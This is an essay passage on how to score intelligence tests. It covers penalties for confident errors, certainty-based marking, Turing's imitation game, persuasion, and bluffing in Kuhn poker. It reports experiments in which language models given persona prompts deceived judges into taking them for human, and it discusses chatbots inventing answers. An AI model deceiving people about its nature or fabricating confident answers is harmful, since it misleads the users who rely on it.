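The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti applied this approach to school tests in 1965. Leclercq and Poumay quote his claim that "Partial knowledge exists" and that detecting it is necessary and feasible. In *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, Massengill and Shuford (1966) went further and defined a person's knowledge about a question as their confidence in each possible answer.

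Poizner and colleagues describe a vocabulary question that asks which word is closest in meaning to "whelp": puppy, snail, scratch, grindstone or duck. Someone who assigns 60% to "puppy" and 40% to "duck" knows more than someone who assigns 20% to each word. Under number-right scoring, both get the same score if the second person guesses "puppy". In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), Shuford, Albert and Massengill showed how to generate an almost unlimited number of proper scoring rules for such questions.

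In theory, such rules should measure knowledge with less noise. To test this, Poizner and colleagues gave 507 students a quiz on obscure subjects, including the history of Kentucky rifles. Each student had a fact sheet that ruled out between one and four of the five options, so the researchers knew how much each student knew. One group picked an answer, another ranked the options, and a third gave probabilities. Two students in the third group had evidently misunderstood or ignored the instructions. With those two excluded, an ordinary 25-question test would have needed 16 more questions to track knowledge as well as the probability scores did.

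Ranking the options did almost as well, however, at the equivalent of 13 extra questions, without asking students to state their confidence. Most of the gain seems to have come from letting students show what they knew about the options they didn't choose. A follow-up with vocabulary questions from an intelligence test also found that both methods gave more consistent scores than picking one answer, but only 63 students took part.

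The best-known practical scheme is certainty-based marking. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, described an early version for medical students at University College London. After each answer, the student chooses a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3. A right answer earns that number of marks, while a wrong one earns 0, −2 or −6. If p is the chance of being right, the expected marks are p at level 1, 4p − 2 at level 2 and 9p − 6 at level 3. Level 1 is therefore the best choice when p is below two thirds, level 2 when it is between two thirds and 80%, and level 3 when it is above 80%.

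| Chance of being right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **0.50** | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.80 | **2.55** |

Candidate B, who knew 60 answers out of 100 and guessed the other 40, scores far more by being honest about which answers were guesses. B earns 190 marks by choosing level 3 for the known answers and level 1 for the guesses, but only 30 by claiming level 3 for everything. A, who leaves the same 40 questions blank, earns 180, slightly less than the honest B, because a wrong guess at level 1 loses no marks.

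Students seem to use the scale well. In 107 practice sessions, they were right 56% of the time at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3, each within the range where that level gives the best average score. Only four sessions showed clear overconfidence. These students had volunteered to practise, so they may have been more careful than most. The scheme later spread to real exams. Gardner-Medwin's *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (2006) covers 17 medical exams, each with more than 300 students, and *Confidence-Based Marking* describes the results as more reliable and valid than simple counts of correct answers. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* explains the same scale to teachers who use the online learning platform.

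A scoring rule gives students a reason to report their confidence honestly only if they understand it, so a more elaborate scale isn't necessarily better. Leclercq and Poumay found that untrained adults could reliably distinguish only about seven levels of certainty. After years of using a scoring system with twelve values, they also concluded that it encouraged students to claim 60% confidence every time as a safe way to collect marks.

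Stated confidence is most valuable when people act on their beliefs. Leclercq and Poumay describe 38 diabetic patients who answered 39 questions about their illness before and after training. The share of right answers rose from 76% to 89%, but the share of answers that were wrong and held with at least 90% confidence fell only from 10% to 7%. A patient who is sure of the wrong treatment probably won't ask a nurse about it, as an unsure patient might.

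### Stanovich and the limits of IQ tests

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009) that IQ tests leave out much of what people mean by good thinking. Test takers are given the problem, so the tests measure how well they reason when prompted. They don't measure whether someone would notice the need to reason, look for contrary evidence, or hold opinions only as firmly as the evidence allows. Stanovich coined "dysrationalia" for a failure to think rationally despite adequate intelligence.

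People can misjudge their limits by underestimating what they can work out, as well as by overestimating what they know. A puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque shows the first kind of mistake. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80% of people say it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at the unmarried George, and if she isn't, the married Jack is looking at her. Most people could follow these two steps, but they stop before trying them. Their reply sounds modest, but they are confidently wrong about what the evidence can show.

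In *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published a long test of rational thinking, one part of which measures calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their knowledge. But Stanovich preferred to reserve the word "intelligence" for what IQ tests measure, so that people would stop treating a high IQ as proof of good judgment. His argument is a strong reason to test calibration, but not to include it in an intelligence score.

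The case for including knowledge of one's own limits can rest on the distinction between ability and disposition. If a tester doesn't explain how errors count, a candidate's caution largely reflects habit. But if the tester explains a proper scoring rule beforehand, as an open rubric does for error penalties, every candidate has the same reason to report their confidence honestly. Equally knowledgeable candidates then differ mostly in how well they can tell their good answers from their bad ones, which looks like maximum performance in Cronbach's sense. Whether this ability goes along with a high IQ is a separate, empirical question.

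### Is the penalty arbitrary?

A defender of number-right scoring can ask why a wrong answer should lose 3 points rather than 1 or 9, since the choice can change who ranks first. The second person in the earlier table is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% on the rest. Another person might be right 75% of the time but unable to tell which of their answers are better. With a penalty of 1, the second person answers only the stronger half and averages 0.45 points per question, while the other, who knows more overall, answers everything and ranks first with 0.50. With a penalty of 4, the second person ranks first with 0.375 because they can tell which answers are better, while the other does best to leave every question blank and scores zero.

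But number-right scoring makes this choice too. Massengill and Shuford describe a family of rules that give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed credit for a blank. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds that credit, so a credit of 0.75 has the same effect as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. Number-right scoring belongs to this family, with the credit set at zero. A tester who uses it has decided that an error is no worse than an admission of ignorance, and that decision needs defending at least as much as any other choice of credit.

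Sometimes the size of the penalty doesn't affect the ranking. The second person in the table does at least as well as the first under every penalty, because the two are equally accurate and the second has better resolution. In practice, rankings can be fairly stable even when accuracy differs. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial systems that answer questions from a supplied collection of documents. Google's system was the most accurate, at 96.8% against 94.8% for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's ranked first at every penalty from 1 to 9.

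That result depends partly on another scoring decision. The documents lacked the answers to 18 of the 1,000 questions, and the study counted any answer to those questions as an error, even a correct one, because the systems were supposed to rely on the documents. The published rates imply that, without this rule, Google's system would still lead at a penalty of 1 and OpenAI's would overtake it at about 2. The study comes from CustomGPT.ai, whose own system finished last of the three at the main penalty of 4.

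A tester can also avoid choosing a single penalty by averaging over all the thresholds. Terven and colleagues use a version of the penalty rule in which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and a blank earns nothing. This is the usual rule multiplied by 1 − t, so answering still raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds t. Suppose a candidate has a confidence of q in an answer and gives it whenever q is above the threshold. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one loses q²/2. Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy and halving the result gives the average score across a whole test. A tester who uses this combination, the same one that removed the reward for deliberate nonsense, is in effect applying every penalty at once.

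Giving every threshold equal weight is still a choice, and each set of weights gives a different proper scoring rule. An examiner of pilots might care mostly about thresholds near 100%, while someone hiring people to suggest cheap experiments might care more about low ones. Leclercq and Poumay vary their standards in a similar way. They give a bonus in subjects such as history or art when a person's average confidence in their right answers is above 50%, but they set the standard at 90% for diabetic patients.

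James would not have expected logic to settle the matter. He thought Clifford's rule expressed a fear of being fooled, and the willingness to risk error expressed a hope of finding the truth. Mathematics can make honest reporting the best policy under any of these scoring rules, but it can't determine how much a mistake matters. For a pilot or a patient, the consequences of an error help answer that question. A test of general intelligence isn't designed for a particular use, so its designer has less basis for judging how much a mistake matters.

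## The case for rewarding influence over other minds

Counting correct answers and penalizing errors both require an answer key, but much of what people do with their minds has none. They negotiate, teach, console and campaign, and their success depends on what someone else ends up believing or doing. Some people argue that a measure of intelligence should give credit for persuasion, based on Turing's proposal that a human judge should decide whether a machine thinks, on theories that intelligence evolved for social life, or on the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.

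### Turing's judge

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, type answers to an interrogator's questions. The man tries to pass as the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator tell them apart. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the usual modern version, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

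Players in Turing's imitation game earn no credit for true answers, and Turing let them brag as much as they liked. In one of his sample exchanges, a player asked to add 34957 and 70764 pauses for about 30 seconds, then answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Number-right scoring would give this answer no credit, but it is a good move for a machine, because instant and perfect arithmetic would reveal that it isn't human.

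Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this was a forecast and not part of the criterion, although people often treat the 70% figure as the pass mark.

Philosophers disagree about why we can learn anything about a machine from a judge's mistake in the Turing test. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes a behaviourist answer, that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks, and an inductive answer, that success in the game is evidence that the machine can imitate the relevant features of a thinking brain. Diane Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, argues more radically that Turing saw intelligence much as some philosophers see colour or beauty, as depending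 partly on how observers respond. In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we see it in something depends on our own "state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. On Proudfoot's reading, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world and in a game with no restriction on topics, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator, though a machine that fails may still be intelligent.

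This reading explains why Turing hid the players, made the machine deceive and recorded the interrogator's mistakes, when a set of tasks would have been enough to measure the machine's behaviour. If Proudfoot is right, the average judge's response is part of what intelligence is, just as the way tomatoes look to normal observers is part of what makes them red. It would then be a mistake to treat the judge as an unreliable instrument for detecting intelligence.

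But interrogators say which player seems human, and a player can seem human without seeming clever. The wrong sum in Turing's example makes the player seem more human but no cleverer. How much this matters depends on what judges pay attention to, which researchers have now studied.

### Language models take the test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released in 2025), Jones and Bergen ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. Everyone played four games as the interrogator and four as the person being questioned. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

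Jones and Bergen told each language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. Some models also received a persona prompt to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human, so 50% means interrogators did no better than chance.

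| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | **73%** |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | **56%** |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 and Llama both passed the Turing test when given a persona, and interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human much more often than the real people. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that such models have passed only a very simple version of the test, at which human judges do badly. Jones and Bergen partly answered this by running another 396 games, which lasted fifteen minutes each and had nearly three times as many messages. With a persona, GPT-5 won 59% of these games and Llama won 56%, while ELIZA won 17% (Popular AI, *AI passed the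 Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, 2026). Llama's and ELIZA's win rates were both about ten points lower than in the shorter games with Prolific players, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little. They still couldn't reliably tell Llama from a person.

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without changing the model, and it would be strange to say that instructions about slang doubled its intelligence. The shorter prompt had also told the model to pass as human, but the model didn't find the right manner on its own. This weakens the argument a defender of the test might make, that 73% reflects the model's ability and 36% only its habit of politeness. Jones and Bergen found the right manner by trying five prompts and seven models, so they deserve some of the credit for the higher score. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*,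 Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires.

A later experiment casts some doubt on that. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that human players received and asked it to write its own instructions for playing the part. They ran the test in Finnish, expecting judges to beat chance because models have seen much less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were too unsure to count. The model had evidently worked out a good enough manner for itself, although the software also matched the length of its replies to the human's. The sample is too small to show that judges were guessing. With 17 right out of 33, their true success rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 68%. If a machine passes whenever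 judges don't significantly beat chance, using fewer judges makes the test easier to pass.

The lowest scores in the table are a bigger problem for the test than the highest. GPT-4o can write computer programs and explain contract law, while ELIZA mostly turns people's remarks back into questions, yet they scored about the same. GPT-4o had convinced 77% of judges when it was given a persona in an earlier version of the game with only one witness. So a model's manner strongly affected its score, while large differences in ability hardly did.

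The interrogators' accounts help explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for a verdict concerned style, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation. One of the most reliable reasons was that a witness didn't know something that an AI would know. So even on Proudfoot's reading, these results don't show that the models appeared intelligent to the average interrogator, because most interrogators weren't looking for intelligence. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 1,916 human judges and tasks that include describing pictures and estimating colours, but those judges also had to decide who was human.

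### Social intelligence and its evolution

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike made a case for social skill in his 1920 article "Intelligence and Its Uses". He distinguished social intelligence from mechanical and abstract intelligence. He described it as the ability to understand and manage other people and to act wisely in dealing with them, and noted that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman. Thorndike's social intelligence is broader than persuasion, because a person can understand others well without wanting to influence them.

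Other psychologists have argued that social life is the reason people are intelligent. The English psychologist Nicholas Humphrey spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and saw that they had plenty of food, few predators and little to do but eat, sleep and play. Yet apes do well on laboratory tests of reasoning. In "The Social Function of Intellect" (1976), he proposed that apes need their intelligence to deal with one another. An ape in a group has to predict the behavior of others who are also predicting and reacting, as in chess. Each gain in one animal's cunning makes the problem harder for the rest, so intelligence should tend to increase over the generations.

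The psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten sharpened the idea in their 1988 collection *Machiavellian Intelligence*. They had seen a young baboon approach an adult who had just dug up a root, look around and scream as if she had attacked him. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the root. Byrne and Whiten gathered many similar reports from other primate researchers. In 2004, Byrne and Nadia Corp found that species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, deceived one another more often, even after adjusting for how long observers had spent with each species.

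The evidence that social life drove the growth of the brain is mixed. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size or other measures of social life did. Finding ripe fruit may demand as much intelligence as managing rivals. Group size is a crude measure of social difficulty, though, so this result weakens Humphrey's theory without refuting it.

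In "Why Do Humans Reason?" (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to judge the arguments others give them. This would explain why people are so good at finding support for what they already believe. The habit helps an advocate persuade others, though it is a flaw in someone looking for the truth alone.

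It would also explain why people often reason better together. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must say which ones they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, about one person in ten solved the puzzle alone, but about three quarters of small groups solved it after discussing it.

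Mercier and Sperber's theory supports a different test from the one C would win. Argument improves thinking only if listeners reject bad arguments, and the theory predicts that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues confirmed this in 2016 by showing people their own earlier arguments as if they were someone else's. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument. A test built on this theory should therefore give as much credit for seeing through C's arguments as for persuading people as C does.

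The original use of an ability doesn't determine how to measure it now. Feathers may have evolved to keep animals warm, but nobody judges how well a bird flies by how warm its feathers keep it. Still, if the evolutionary theories are right, social problems can be among the hardest that a mind has to solve, and a test without them may miss something important.

### Intelligence as achieving goals

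The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reach persuasion without any special interest in social life. After reviewing dozens of definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, summarise intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

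- π is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, which takes the same history and produces the agent's next observation and reward. A reward is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
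- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Because it is an average over everything that might happen, one lucky success counts for little.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the final score, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

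Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. The formula has no term for truth, so reward counts equally however the agent earns it. Suppose that one environment is the earlier 100-question test marked by a machine, and another is the same test marked by the persuadable judge. Each accepted answer earns 0.01. B can expect 0.70 from the machine and 0.80 from the judge, while C can expect 0.55 and 0.95. If the two environments are equally complex, B and C tie at 1.50 times the weight the environments share, because C's success with the judge makes up for knowing less. A profitable bluff at poker would count in the same way.

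The weights make this a much weaker argument for rewarding persuasion. A program that simulates a human judge must be far longer than one that compares answers with a list, and each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If the judge adds one bit, B leads by 1.10 to 1.025. If the judge adds 100 bits, the judge's environment counts about 10³⁰ times less. Legg and Hutter accept the same consequence for Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, which scores very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. Some short programs will contain simple rivals or partners that an agent can influence, but skill at persuading people hardly affects the total.

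The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this principle as a basis for defining intelligence. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change with the programming language used to measure complexity, and that nobody can compute K exactly. A tester could instead weight environments by how often people encounter them, and persuasion would then count heavily. A tester using the formula must therefore still choose what matters, just as one using a proper scoring rule must choose how large the penalty for an error should be.

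The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the broad idea without the mathematics in his essay "The Power of Intelligence" (2007). He argues that charisma and social skill come from the brain, so it is a mistake to say that success takes them in addition to intelligence. In his view, "intelligence" should refer to whatever allowed humans to build cities and reach the moon, which includes the ability to get other humans to cooperate.

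This is a good reply to anyone who thinks of intelligence as skill at exams. But the brain also produces shyness, courage and a taste for sweet food, so not everything the brain produces is part of intelligence. Some influence also comes from outside the brain. If C persuades the judge because C is tall, rich or has a pleasant voice, a measure of goals achieved would count those advantages as intelligence, unless the tester gave them to every candidate or hid them. Turing's typed messages hide them, which is a strength of his design.

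### Look-up tables and trickery

The philosopher Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that a machine could pass Turing's test without any intelligence. In his example, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in the time allowed. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the present one and types its next line. Block concluded that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

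Nobody could build Block's look-up table machine. If a conversation has 100 words and each could be any of ten, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block argued that the machine is logically possible, which is enough to refute the claim that intelligence is the ability to pass the Turing test. His objection doesn't apply to Proudfoot's version of the criterion, which covers only machines in the actual world, and she notes that Turing had discussed a giant look-up table in 1952. The objection also doesn't refute the inductive view, since evidence can be strong without being conclusive.

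Legg and Hutter point out that Block's objection applies to every test that considers only outward behaviour, which includes most intelligence tests. A candidate who has memorised a stolen answer key is a small version of Block's machine, and would get full marks for accuracy. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer scoring with an answer key to scoring with a judge. If anything, a judge who can ask unexpected follow-up questions is harder to prepare for.

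Hector Levesque, who devised the puzzle about Jack, Anne and George, complains in "On Our Best Behaviour" (2014) that Turing's test depends on deceiving the judge. A machine has to invent a false identity, and the chatbots that did well in annual competitions used jokes, changes of subject and emotional outbursts to avoid answers that would reveal they were machines. Levesque wanted to know whether a machine could answer a question that requires understanding.

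Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed replacing the Turing test with a test that has an answer key. In a typical question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the candidate must say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. People find this easy, and Levesque hoped that a machine would need common sense to do it. By 2019, language models were answering about 90% of these questions correctly, but many researchers doubted that the models had acquired common sense. An answer key can stop candidates from charming the marker, but they may still reach the right answers through shortcuts.

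Defenders of Turing's test can also reply that fooling someone who is trying not to be fooled takes skill. The liar has to keep a story consistent, guess what the other person suspects and respond in time. Jones acknowledges that this skill is deceit, calling the test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's account of the research. How much skill it takes depends on the judge, and five minutes of small talk isn't very demanding.

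### The choice of audience

How well a performance persuades can depend on the audience. Llama with a persona won 65% of its games against people from Prolific but only 45% against undergraduates, who may have been able to ask each other about life on campus. Legg and Hutter recall a competition in which a judge mistook a woman for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare", although the same knowledge would have earned her marks in an exam.

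Segersven and Henttonen treat this dependence as the point of the test. Sociologists have long used imitation games to find out whether outsiders can pass as members of a group, and the result depends on the imitator's fluency and how well insiders know what to ask. In a game with rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. In the Finnish test, judges who relied on slang and grammar were wrong more often than right, because they took casual Finnish as a sign of human writing. On this account, the test measures whether someone can pass as a member of a particular community, so a score from one community needn't predict a score from another.

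One reply is to standardise the audience by using a large random panel, giving every candidate the same time and reporting the average, as Proudfoot's reference to an *average* interrogator suggests. That would make candidates tested at the same time comparable. But audiences learn, and a reply that fooled people in 1966 may fool nobody who has used chatbots for years. IQ tests have a related problem, since testers must regularly update what counts as an average score. However, a correct answer on an IQ test stays correct after the update, while a reply scored by judges can gain or lose credit even if nobody has found a mistake in it.

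### Social tests without an answer key

Thorndike doubted that social intelligence could be tested conveniently, because the person being tested would need real people to respond to. Psychologists soon tried to test it with pencil and paper. People taking the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, from the 1920s, judged what to do in awkward situations and matched names to faces. In 1937, Thorndike's son Robert and Saul Stein reviewed the evidence and concluded that the test mostly measured skill with words.

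The harder problem is deciding which answers are correct. The psychologists John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso faced it in their widely used test of emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions. One of their solutions is consensus scoring, which gives each answer credit in proportion to how many people in a large reference group chose it. If 60% of the group think a face shows sadness, 30% tiredness and 10% anger, those answers earn 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

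Under this rule, people who read faces better than the crowd get lower scores. If the person in the photograph really was angry, the few who noticed score 0.1. On Levesque's puzzle about Anne, consensus scoring would give more than 0.8 for the popular wrong answer and less than 0.2 for the right one. The rule can identify people who misunderstand emotions that almost everyone else understands, but not people with exceptional insight.

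Mayer and colleagues reply that emotional signals resemble words, whose meanings depend on how most people use them. They also asked 21 emotion researchers to answer the questions, and in 2003 reported that the experts largely agreed with a general sample of 2,112 people, and agreed with one another even more. This makes it less likely that the crowd is badly wrong. But if the experts mostly choose the popular answers, scoring people against the experts' answers isn't much better at identifying those with unusual insight. Testers could instead ask the person in the photograph what they felt, though people sometimes hide their feelings or misjudge them.

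A test of persuasion can avoid this difficulty because whether a listener changed their mind is a matter of fact. The tester can record listeners' opinions before and after they hear each candidate, as researchers do in persuasion experiments with AI systems. The judge who accepted C's wrong answers was mistaken about the subject of the exam, but a listener who goes from opposing a policy to supporting it has changed their mind whether or not the policy is good. Such a test could be as objective as Gignac and Szodorai require.

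To separate skill at persuasion from the advantage of being right, the tester would have to assign positions at random, so every candidate would argue for some claims they knew to be false. Candidates who refused to mislead anyone would lose marks on those claims, however persuasive they were, just as A loses marks under number-right scoring for refusing to guess.

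## Whether bluffing is a form of intelligence

Poker players have to play whatever hand they are dealt, and a good player can win with the worst hand at the table by bluffing. Poker is therefore a natural place to look for a kind of persuasion that deserves credit as intelligence. Mathematicians can calculate how often a perfect player would bluff in a simple version of the game, and the answer depends on how much the bluffer privately knows.

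### Bluffs, lies, guesses and bullshit

A bluffer pretends to be stronger or better informed than they are in order to influence someone else, so they must at least suspect that they are exaggerating. A liar states something they believe to be false. Many bluffs contain no lie. A poker player who bets heavily on a worthless hand, for example, hasn't stated anything. Telling a friend that you love a present you dislike is one of many lies that aren't bluffs. A guess is an answer from someone who doesn't know whether it is right, and it becomes a bluff only if the guesser pretends to know. A confident error is a wrong answer presented as certain, whatever the speaker's motive.

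Bullshit is harder to classify. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* defines its essence as indifference to how things really are. Frankfurt discusses a story in which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein visited a friend after she had her tonsils out. She said she felt like a dog that had been run over, and Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know how such a dog feels. On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein objected that she had made up a description without caring whether it was accurate, not that she had lied. Bullshit can therefore be true by accident, just as a forged banknote can be a perfect copy and still be a forgery because of how it was made.

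Frankfurt puts bullshit closer to bluffing than to lying, because both depend more on fakery than on falsehood. But they differ in a way that matters more than this similarity for measuring intelligence. A person can bullshit without knowing or caring what the truth is, while a bluffer has to know at least that their hand is weak.

Four cases show how the categories work:

- **A poker player** who bets on the lowest card is bluffing but not lying.
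- **An exam candidate** who ticks a box at random on a machine-marked sheet is guessing. If the same candidate hasn't read the set book and fills a page with confident generalities for a human examiner, that is a bluff. It is usually also bullshit, though a careful candidate might check that every vague sentence is true, which is awkward for Frankfurt's definition.
- **A job applicant** who knows ten words of French and claims to be fluent is both lying and bluffing. Another applicant might sincerely overrate their French and make the same claim, which would be a confident error. The interviewer hears the same words from both.
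- **A chatbot** is asked what "RTCF" stands for in a company memo and replies "Regional Transport Coordination Forum", which it has made up. If the real name is different, this is a confident error.

The chatbot is also bluffing only if it has some internal sign that its answer is weak and hides this to influence the user. If ten fresh conversations produce ten different expansions, the system has no settled answer, but that doesn't prove that it registered its own ignorance. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in "ChatGPT Is Bullshit" (2024) that Frankfurt's term "bullshit" fits such cases better than "lie" or "hallucination", because the designers built these systems to produce plausible text whether or not it is true. A tester can count confident errors without knowing whether they were bluffs, but can't identify a bluff from the answer alone.

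### How often to bluff

Suppose two players have P units in the pot and one of them bets B more. The bettor has either the winning hand or nothing. The other player can fold, which gives up the pot, or call, which means paying B for a chance to win P + B. If a share b of the bets are bluffs, calling gains on average

b(P + B) − (1 − b)B

This is zero when b = B / (P + 2B). If the bettor bluffs more often than that, the opponent should always call. If the bettor bluffs less often, the opponent should always fold, so the bettor wins nothing extra with strong hands.

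The opponent has a similar calculation to make. A bluff risks B to win P, so it breaks even when the opponent calls with probability P / (P + B). The size of the bet therefore determines both frequencies:

| Size of bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often to call |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% |
| The whole pot | 33% | 50% |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 33% |

*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives an example with a bet the size of the pot. If a player appears to have a 25% chance of holding the better hand, the player should bluff with one in six weak hands. In 100 such deals, the player would bet on 25 strong hands and bluff on about 12 or 13 of the 75 weak ones, so a third of the bets would be bluffs. The right rate depends on how strong the player's hand looks to the opponent.

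Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, reduced poker to three cards, here called jack, queen and king, so that he could solve it completely. Each player puts one unit in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player can bet one more unit or pass. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a pass, the second player can pass or bet. If the second player bets, the first player must call or fold. Unless somebody folds, the higher card wins.

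Kuhn found the strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) sets them out in terms of a single number, α, which the first player can choose freely between 0 and 1/3:

- The first player opens with a bet on the jack with probability α and on the king with probability 3α, and never on the queen.
- After a pass, the second player always bets the king, bets the jack a third of the time and never bets the queen.
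- Facing a bet, the second player always calls with the king, calls with the queen a third of the time and always folds the jack.

A player who holds the queen and faces a bet knows that the opponent has a jack or a king. The two were equally likely in the deal, but the opponent bets three times as often with a king as with a jack, so one bet in four is a bluff. Calling gains 3 units a quarter of the time and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of zero. This agrees with the formula, since P is 2 and B is 1.

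With perfect play, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand. The first player doesn't have to bluff, because α can be zero, but the second player does. Kuhn's table of payoffs implies that a second player who never bets the jack loses 1/18 of a unit per hand against the best reply, instead of winning 1/18. The opponent can then safely fold the queen whenever the second player bets.

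Whether a player should bluff also depends on the stakes, so bluffing well takes more than boldness. Kuhn showed that when the bet is twice the opening stake, neither player should bluff. A second player who bets the jack after a pass gains two opening stakes if the opponent folds a queen, but loses the bet if the opponent has a king. These outcomes are equally likely, so with a bet that large, the bluff gains nothing on average, even against someone who folds every queen.

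### What a bluffer has to know

A player who can't tell a jack from a king but knows when the card is a queen has to bet jacks and kings at the same rate, so half of the bets are bluffs instead of a quarter. An opponent with a queen can call every time and gain an average of one unit. To bluff at the right rate, players must distinguish their own good hands from their bad ones, an ability called resolution. In ordinary poker, where players rarely know for certain who is ahead, they also need well-calibrated estimates of their chances.

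A skilled bluffer and someone who is confidently wrong can look the same from outside, because both give weak and strong answers with the same assurance. A tester could separate them by asking each person in private how likely they are to be right, and scoring the replies with a proper scoring rule. A poker player bluffing with the jack would say 0%, while the confidently wrong person would still say something close to 100%. Bluffing well is evidence of intelligence mainly because it normally requires self-knowledge that the confidently wrong person lacks, and because the bluffer has to work out what someone else will believe.

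Both parts of that argument have gaps. Once somebody has solved the game, a player can bluff correctly with only a list of frequencies and a die. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced Cepheus, a program that plays a two-player form of Texas hold 'em poker. It plays so close to the equilibrium that a perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of the standard opening bet per game. Cepheus bluffs very well without modeling its opponent. It resembles Block's machine in that most of the credit belongs to the people who worked out the strategy.

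To do better than the equilibrium, players need to understand their opponent. A first player in Kuhn's game should bet every jack against someone who folds every queen, because the bet wins 2 units half the time and loses 1 the other half. The same bet always loses against someone who calls with every queen. The equilibrium player ignores these habits and misses the extra profit, which is why *AlphaExploitem* trains a program to exploit weak play. A test that matched players with unfamiliar opponents, each with a different weakness, would measure social intelligence better than one that rewarded play close to the equilibrium.

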